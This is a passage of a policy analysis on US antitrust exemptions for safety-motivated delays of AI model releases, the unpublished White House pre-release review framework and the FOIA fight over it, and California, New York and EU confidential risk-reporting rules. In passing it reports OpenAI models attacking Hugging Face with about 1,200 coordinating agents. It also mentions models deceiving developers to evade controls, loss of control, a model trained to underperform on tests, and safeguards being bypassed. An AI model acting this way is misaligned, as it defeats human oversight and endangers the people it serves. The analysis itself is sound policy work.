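Some members of Congress wanted to exempt coordinated delays from antitrust law altogether. Gold reported in September 2026 that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. The exemption did not survive later negotiations, and it is unclear who objected or why. Gold's article pictures Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The two introduced a separate bill on July 23, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and the lost provision probably resembled it.

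In June, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had offered a very similar text for the House version of the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, then sponsored the House counterpart of the Schiff-Banks bill. Senator Schiff's office presented the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Companies say Chinese developers have done this to American models on a large scale.

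The bill goes well beyond distillation. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, and it would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of a model. The covered risks include:

- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran
- help with making biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
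- loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down.

AI self-improvement and security weaknesses also count if they could lead to one of these outcomes.

A coordinated delay would qualify only if reducing such risks was its "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other aim. If sued, the companies would have to prove this and their good faith. Proving both would give them a complete defence instead of a limit on damages. This would solve the problem Felstead's amendment leaves, because safety would become the legal test. The test could still be hard to pass, since a company that persuades its closest competitor to wait usually gains commercially.

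The Senate bill requires companies to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written description of the risk they want to reduce and the scope of the restriction before they start a coordinated delay. Latta's version also required notice to the FTC. Neither text requires companies to state how long the delay will last or what will end it, unless officials treat those points as part of the restriction's scope. A developer acting on its own would not have to notify anyone that it is holding back a model.

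The public would get no outline under the Senate bill, which requires officials to withhold the notice "without discretion", along with any derived information that would reveal its substance. The notice could also be "used solely for the purpose of section 4", which covers injunctions. Read literally, this would stop antitrust lawyers who received a warning about biological weapons from passing it to the government's biosecurity experts.

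The secrecy also weakens a safeguard that the sponsors kept in the bill, the right of private plaintiffs to sue over conduct outside the exemption. A subscriber cannot challenge an agreement without knowing that it exists, and the sealed notice might be the only record outside the companies. In practice, the Justice Department would do most of the enforcement. It could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The second ground would let officials act against a pause that helped a less careful developer take the lead.

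Another gap in the drafting concerns delays. The bill states that its information-sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but its clause on delays has no such limit. The exclusive-purpose test would have to exclude that conduct instead.

The Just Security article says abuse is highly unlikely because of the burden of proof, the prior notice and the injunctions. Its authors developed an earlier legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors, so they are not neutral judges. They have some evidence that antitrust law discourages useful conversations. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ...". But his testimony is about sharing information, and it is not enough to justify letting companies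 agree to withhold products.

AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists the separate bill as only introduced as of late July. The defence bill advanced further, but without the exemption that senators had secured. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by October 15.

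### Merger filings, business review letters and defence agreements

Under the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period*, companies planning a large merger must notify both antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The agencies keep the filing secret from the public, but the law expressly preserves disclosure to Congress and its authorised committees. The Schiff-Banks bill has no such provision. The public can still learn of a filing if the agencies end the waiting period early, because they must then publish a notice that neither intends to act against the deal.

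A business review letter is far more public. The Justice Department publishes the company's request and its own answer, and normally the supporting material too, although a company can ask it to withhold sensitive parts. Two developers using this route would have to explain their delay in a letter their competitors could read. Just Security notes that these reviews often take months, so a short delay could end before the department answered.

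Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a national-defence need. Officials oversee the discussions, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government publishes the agreement in the Federal Register, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress designed the law mainly to secure supplies, so using it to withhold a product would depart considerably from that purpose. The companies would also depend on the government to start the process.

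### An invented 60-day delay

Imagine that Congress has adopted Felstead's amendment and kept the Act's filing rules. Northgate and Calder, two invented developers, have each trained a similar model and are preparing to release it. Northgate's model fails a biological-risk test. On March 1, 2027, the companies sign an agreement to hold back both models for 60 days, and two days later they file with the Justice Department and the FTC. Their public outline, based on the department's template, might read:

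> On March 3, 2027, the Northgate–Calder Model Safety Venture notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of its activities under section 6(a) of the Act. The parties are Northgate AI, Inc., Austin, TX; and Calder Labs, Inc., Seattle, WA. The venture's general area of planned activity is safety testing of general-purpose AI models and a temporary limit on the release of certain models.

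The sealed part would contain the terms and the reasons for them:

- Models: Northgate's N-5 and Calder's Lantern 3. Both companies have finished training, and neither has given customers access.
- Trigger: An outside evaluator asked people without biology training to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Those using N-5 completed 14 of 20 stages correctly, compared with 5 for those using only a search engine. The companies had set a limit of 8.
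- Reason for including Lantern 3: It has not yet taken the test, but it does about as well as N-5 on general biology questions.
- Evidence: The evaluator's report is attached. The evaluator keeps the test questions and the model's answers, and cleared officials can inspect them there.
- Restriction: Neither company will give outsiders access to its model from March 1 to April 29. Both will continue their safety research and keep selling their existing models.
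- Release conditions: A company may release its model earlier if the model scores 8 or less in two consecutive tests. Any extension beyond April 29 requires a new agreement and a new filing.
- Competition safeguards: The companies will not discuss prices, customers or later launch dates.

The fixed end date meets Felstead's requirement of a time limit, but on April 30 either company could release a model that still fails the test. An agreement that lasted until both models passed would be safer, but it might last for years and would look more like a cartel.

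A competitor learns from the outline that Northgate and Calder are both holding back models and connect the delay with safety testing. That is enough reason to launch a rival product quickly or approach their customers. The outline does not disclose the biological risk, the test result, the names of the models or the end date. If the competitor's own model has the same dangerous ability, the outline gives the competitor no particular reason to run a biological test, though it might infer more by combining the outline with other clues.

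The notice's usefulness depends on when it appears. The agencies would have to publish the outline by April 2, when 27 days of the delay remained. But if the companies had taken the full 90 days allowed for filing and the agencies had then taken the full 30 to publish, the outline could have appeared as late as June 29, two months after the delay ended. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, the Justice Department would have known before March 1, and the public would never have received a notice.

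The Act's outline suits antitrust enforcement because customers and officials need to know which competitors are working together. Another developer deciding whether its own model is safe needs to know about the hazard much more than the names. Adding "biological risk" to the outline would help that developer, but would also tell a thief which two companies had a model worth stealing to cause biological harm. A separate alert could describe the failed test to other developers without naming Northgate or Calder.

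## The unpublished White House framework for reviewing AI models

In August 2026 the Trump administration said it had finished a framework for reviewing frontier models before release. It showed the text to a group of AI companies but declined to publish it. By then officials had intervened in two releases without publishing the standard they were applying. Companies that file under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act also keep their details secret, but anyone can read the Act to learn what they had to file.

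### Two government restraints in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the Commerce Department letter that led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter's ban on foreign nationals extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy later brought over the review framework.

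The public heard about the order from Anthropic, which announced it the same day. Commerce had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security notes, but never to control access to an AI model. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg published it on June 16.

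Lawyers could then compare the letter with the published export rules, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the two matched poorly. Commerce had cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but had restricted foreign nationals of every country. It had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. On June 23 the company Legion LegalTech challenged the order in court.

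David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, defended the order. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had got past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) reports that the government presented its evidence verbally and that the two sides settled the models' return through private letters. No published standard explains what triggered the order or what satisfied the government. Commerce first let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls on June 30. It has not disclosed the partners' names or how it chose them.

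Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the request on June 24, according to The Information, and the press reported it a day later. OpenAI confirmed it on June 26 in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), adding that such a process should not "become the long-term default". About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

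The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

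That answer makes it harder to hold the government to account. Anthropic's customers could sue over an order, but if OpenAI chose to delay GPT-5.6 after a friendly conversation, its customers had no government decision to challenge.

### What the executive order provides

The administration was meanwhile writing a standing procedure under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump had signed on June 2. The order gave officials 60 days to create two things.

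The first is a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. Officials must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) conducts electronic spying and protects government systems. Its director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

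The second is a voluntary framework that developers can use to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose trusted partners who will get the model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. It also does not require the framework to be published or its use to be reported to Congress.

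In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer could give a model to the government on March 1, to partners on March 31, and to the public in May. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside it.

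### What the press has reported about the framework

On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Staff reviewed it with companies the next day. Everything public about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended such meetings or heard about them. The right-hand column of the table draws on their accounts collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) and on Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

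| Question | Executive order | Press accounts of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national-security risk, with neither term clearly defined |
| Who decides? | The NSA director, after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review |
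| When does the review happen? | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | For up to 30 days before release, on a version as close to launch-ready as possible |
| What protects the model meanwhile? | Unspecified rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property | A high-security environment, logged access and limits on use by the developer's own employees |
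| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government select them together | Unknown, including whether any foreign government qualifies |
| What about open-weight models? | No mention | Apparently left out |

If the reports are right, the limit on employees would extend the framework to internal use as well as release. Developers use their unreleased models internally, and one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. A review that restricted internal use would address that danger, but the developer would lose up to a month of work with its best model. The order mentions nondisclosure requirements for the government's access, but outsiders do not know whether the framework bars developers from telling customers or investors that a review is delaying a product.

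The omission of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to explain. Nobody can withdraw such a model after publication, which is a reason to review it beforehand. The open-weight models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them voluntarily, but American developers publish weights too. Nolan found that some of these American developers did not know whether they could submit a model. Some people expected the omission to help these developers because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

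### The case for secrecy

The administration has said little to defend its decision not to publish the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official acknowledges that some of the material is unclassified but says "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", without explaining why. Officials gave reasons when they discussed particular models, and others follow from the framework's purpose.

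If developers knew the test questions, one could train a model to do badly on them, and the government would then clear a dangerous model. Publishing the threshold could help foreign intelligence services. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so its view of which skills are newly dangerous may reflect methods it uses itself.

Officials also wanted a staggered release to give US intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). If a model has found hundreds of flaws in widely used software, defenders need to repair them before attackers start looking for them.

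Secrecy could also protect the models and the partners. A document describing where reviewers keep an unreleased model and who has access to it would help someone steal it. The trusted partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. A list of them would identify organisations that already have a powerful hacking tool, and some of them may guard it less well than the developer does.

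Finally, the scheme depends on companies volunteering. Developers are more likely to hand over their most valuable product weeks before rivals see it if they trust officials to keep it confidential. Officials had 60 days to write the procedure, and they might also want to try it on a few models before committing to it in public.

### The objections

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic at the August 4 meeting, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Some smaller companies have therefore seen the framework too. But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it, and *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*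 (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

A company that has not read the framework cannot tell whether its next model would be covered, how many weeks to allow for a review, or what would happen if the review went badly. This matters more to a startup with six months of money left than to Google. Customers are also left uninformed. If one security firm gets a model a month before its competitor, the competitor may lose contracts without learning that the first firm had early access or how to apply for it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) covers the complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

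Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify, and that the public cannot tell whether officials chose the trusted partners for good reasons or as a favour. The public had reason to be suspicious in 2026. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models when it issued the June order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order publicly. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable capabilities. There may have been a sound technical reason for the difference, and published criteria would have let the administration show it.

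Keeping the framework unpublished also deprives independent evaluators of practical information. On August 26, about six weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. The same day, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of how about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board. Protect Democracy points out that the people now working on safeguards cannot know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, or whether their fixes would conflict with the review's requirements.

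Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, which disputes the argument that its secrecy matters less than a law's because developers can ignore it. The best evidence for that view is Sacks' account of June, in which the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and an export order followed. OpenAI agreed when it was asked two weeks later. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes Altman calling the experience "a very productive process", so OpenAI may have found it tolerable as well as prudent. Nobody has shown that the government would punish a developer for staying out of the August framework, but a developer could hardly weigh that risk without reading the terms.

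The Center for Data Innovation also warns that companies may cooperate and disclose less if being open about a weakness could get their models recalled. This prediction runs against the argument that secrecy encourages candour. A company deciding whether to report a flaw wants the report kept confidential, but it also wants to know in advance what the government will do with it.

### Requests, a lawsuit and letters

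Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies on August 7 for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal authority. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July for government and industry to find and fix software flaws together. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

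The group also asked the agencies to expedite its requests because developers were releasing new models every few weeks. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The Office of Science and Technology Policy replied that the request had to be submitted another way. The Commerce and Treasury departments did not acknowledge their requests within the ten days allowed for deciding whether to expedite them. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies and asked the court to order them to produce the records by September 30.

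A week later, more than two dozen organisations wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left. They argued that the government had a responsibility to "share the parameters of the process" and should also inform Congress. The groups disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they all supported publication because none of them could evaluate a framework they had not read.

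On September 15 Protect Democracy and the government filed a joint status report in which the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement reached that month. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials in early October, before the records were due, to ask how much the industry had influenced the framework.

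On October 30, the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. The Information confirms the refusal. The details come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary by the small news site Bot Mutiny of the government's letter and its Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the agency's grounds for withholding it.

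- The first record is the framework, a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. The government cited Exemptions 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy required by another statute) and 5 (internal deliberations and privileged advice).
- The second is a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority. It cited Exemption 5.
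- The remaining 28 are emails and one letter to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, the last of which protects confidential business information. It said the names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

Exemption 1 is the most surprising ground for withholding the framework, because it covers only properly classified information, and in August a White House official gave reporters the impression that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. Classification rules have long allowed this even after a request arrives, if a senior official takes part. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national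 security". Judges usually defer to such statements, so Exemption 1 may also be the hardest ground to defeat.

The other two grounds look weaker. The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share about cyber threats. A procedure written by officials does not obviously belong in that category. Exemption 5 protects advice that officials receive before they decide, but the Supreme Court held in NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975) that the exemption does not let an agency hide the policy it adopts. The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents, but it will have to explain why the privilege still applies after the text was shown to several technology companies.

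Despite the refusal, the index shows that the emails began on June 25, the day the press reported the request about GPT-5.6, and continued for weeks after the framework was finished. Officials were therefore telling developers which customers could have early access, which seems inconsistent with the White House's statement that companies alone decide the scope of a release. The only legal record the government offered was a draft that predates the signed order by nine days, so either no later analysis of its authority exists or the search did not cover it. The government listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

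As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge could read the 60 pages privately and order the government to release some of them, but that would probably take months.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor quoted by Nolan, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and not inside the national-security apparatus. The change would most affect the NSA director's power to designate models. But moving the work to civilians would not make it public. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, sent Anthropic a confidential letter. To make the rules for future reviews public, the bill would need to explicitly require their publication.

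### Secret rules and secret decisions

Much of the argument mixes secrecy about rules with secrecy about individual decisions. The rules apply to every developer and set out which models the government reviews, who decides, how long the review lasts, and what an organisation must show to become a trusted partner. An individual decision, such as a finding that a particular model is covered or has failed a test, applies to one developer. The reasons for secrecy mostly support keeping decisions secret, and often only temporarily.

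Publishing a finding that a model can break into a common type of server is dangerous until someone has repaired the servers. A developer's customer list and launch date are commercially sensitive, and the names of trusted partners could attract thieves. Publishing a rule that reviews last up to 30 days, or that a partner must operate critical infrastructure and pass a security audit, would reveal none of this information. Officials' need for frank advice is a reason to withhold drafts of a rule, but not the rule they adopt. The government could black out any passages describing how reviewers guard a model and release the rest, although it told Protect Democracy that no part of any record could reasonably be separated for release.

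The two June cases show why publishing the rules matters more than publishing each decision. Commerce kept its order to Anthropic confidential, but it acted under export regulations that anyone can read. When the order leaked, lawyers found within days where it departed from those regulations. With GPT-5.6, the public learned of the restraint almost at once, first from press reports and then from OpenAI, but could not judge it because there was no published standard to compare it with.

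The government could reasonably have delayed publication for a few months to try out the new procedure, if it had announced a publication date. It gave no date, and by mid-September it had been clearing partners for nearly three months.

The threshold for a covered model does not fit this division neatly. It is a rule, since it applies to every developer, but there is a good security argument against publishing it. The order partly addresses this by letting officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company can learn privately where its own model stands. The company still cannot tell from its own assessment whether officials measured its competitor by the same standard. Only someone who can see the results for several developers, such as the cleared staff of a congressional committee, could check that, and nothing in the order gives those staff access.

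## Confidential risk reports to regulators in California, New York and the European Union

Unlike the White House, California, New York and the European Union have published their rules for frontier developers. Anyone can look up which safety reports a company must file, with whom and when, but the reports are mostly confidential. Almost all of these reporting duties begin when a company releases a model, uses it or causes harm with it. If a model fails a safety test and the company decides not to release it, the company usually does not have to disclose this.

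As of early December 2026, California's law has been in force for eleven months, and New York's is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

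### California: from the company to the public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less computing is not covered, however capable it is. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

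A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website describing how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses that assessment when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively in-house. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

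An analysis for the California State Assembly pointed out that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. A company only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks. But it must then follow its own framework, and the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer could therefore bind itself by promising in its framework to give public notice whenever a model failed a safety threshold, because breaking that promise would be illegal. It could still drop the promise later if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

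A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for testing does not count as a release, so evaluators can have a model for months before any report is due.

The company may redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If a report says, "We have removed the results of one biological test for public safety," readers learn that the test took place and can ask whether anyone independent has seen the results. Without the explanation, they might not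 know anything was missing. But the company makes the redactions itself, and the Act does not require it to send the full version to a regulator.

Large developers also send confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. They must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Act does not specify what the summary should contain.

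All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
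- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it.

The OES form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

The public cannot get the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through California's public-records law. The legislators who wrote the exemption said that releasing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) wrote that incident reports would go to legislators and the governor instead, possibly with trade secrets removed, but the Act does not require the reports to be shared. OES or the Attorney General "may" send them to the Legislature, the governor,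 the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks.

The law has no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, which OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators therefore have no clear way to obtain the documents most likely to mention a model that a company is using but will not release.

From January 1, 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, has a space for a link to each yearly report, so the public will probably be able to read them. Anonymity will be difficult because few companies train models this large. If a report describes a single theft of model weights, and one developer is known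 to have had a break-in that year, readers will guess which developer it was. OES may respond by publishing little more than a count of incidents. The Act does not require OES to include anything from the internal-use summaries.

### New York's changes to the California model

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

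The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of SB 53, including the published framework, the transparency report on release and the rule on explaining redactions. Companies will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. They will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A company that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries will need the office's agreement.

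New York's office may share both the internal-use summaries and the incident reports with other government bodies. Reports it shares remain exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. But the clause that exempts the summaries in the office's own files cites section 1421 of the Act instead of section 1422, which contains the duty to send them. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though a requester could argue otherwise.

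The office's first yearly report is due in 2028 and will go to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two technology committees. It can include anything the office considers relevant to frontier-model safety, so it could include the number of models companies had held back, if the office had that information.

The office might be able to find out by using its power to make rules implementing the Act. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it could try to require delay notices without a new law. A developer might object that the Act's examples of such requirements, such as information after an incident, are much narrower. A simpler defence might be that the Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which could exclude a model built and shelved in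 San Francisco.

### The European Union's code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. They can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, and companies may show this in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

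A company that has signed the code must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report is far more detailed than anything California receives. It must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgment wrong, and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Companies may remove only what national-security law requires them to. They must update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due in less than a month.

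The European Union's code gives the public less information than it gives regulators. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Unlike California's law, the code does not require companies to explain what they removed, so European readers may not notice that anything is missing.

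Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets. A separate EU regulation lets anyone request documents from the Commission, but it has exceptions for commercial interests and public security.

The code's incident rules cover more than California's. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must later send an analysis of the root cause. California usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

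### A finished model that nobody releases

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and an outside evaluator finds that it substantially helps beginners make a dangerous pathogen. The executives cancel the release and say nothing. They might store the weights where no one can use them, or let their own researchers keep using the model.

| Regime | If the weights are locked away | If staff keep using the model |
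|---|---|---|
| California | No report | OES gets a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use |
| New York, from January 2027 | No report | The state office gets a similar summary, if the model has a link to New York |
| EU code | No Model Report, but the company keeps a record that the AI Office can request | The same, though a report on a related model might mention it |

In California and New York, a company that holds back a model after a failed safety test publishes no transparency report, because it has released nothing. The failed test is not a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, such as theft. But the confidential summaries cover only risks from internal use, so they do not have to mention a dangerous model that is stored but not used.

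If researchers do use the model, the summary might disclose a lot or almost nothing. A company could describe the risk from "our internal models" as a group without mentioning that one had failed a test or that the company had cancelled a release.

Companies that follow the EU code must hold a model back if they judge its risks unacceptable, but they do not have to report doing so. The Model Report has a part headed "Reasons for proceeding" and no equivalent for decisions to stop. Companies must keep track of key decisions about risk so that they can show them to the AI Office on request, but officials would need some reason to ask.

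The EU's AI Act may help officials learn that a company has held back a model. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses a computing threshold or the company learns that it will. Officials could then notice if the model never reached the market. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, so a company might argue that it did not have to report a model it never sold.

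Only the developer's staff and the evaluator would certainly know, and the evaluator has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else would depend on a leak or a voluntary announcement. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer could decline to discuss the model, but it might break the law if it blamed the delay on the user interface when the real reason was the pathogen test.

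SB 53 was in force when Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026, but the Act does not appear to have required the company to announce this, which it chose to do in August. Anthropic's confidential summaries may have covered the episode, but outsiders cannot check.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving this gap. Most of the harm from a model occurs after people start using it, and companies drop many models for commercial reasons. It is also hard to define when a model is finished if its developer keeps retraining it. A duty to report failed tests could lead some companies to test less, or to cancel a doubtful project before testing it.

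A failed test is evidence about what other developers may soon build. According to SB 53's preamble, incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". A company is most likely to discover such a capability in a test, but the Act requires the company to report the discovery only if it then releases the model, uses it internally or has an accident with it.

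### What companies could disclose about internal models

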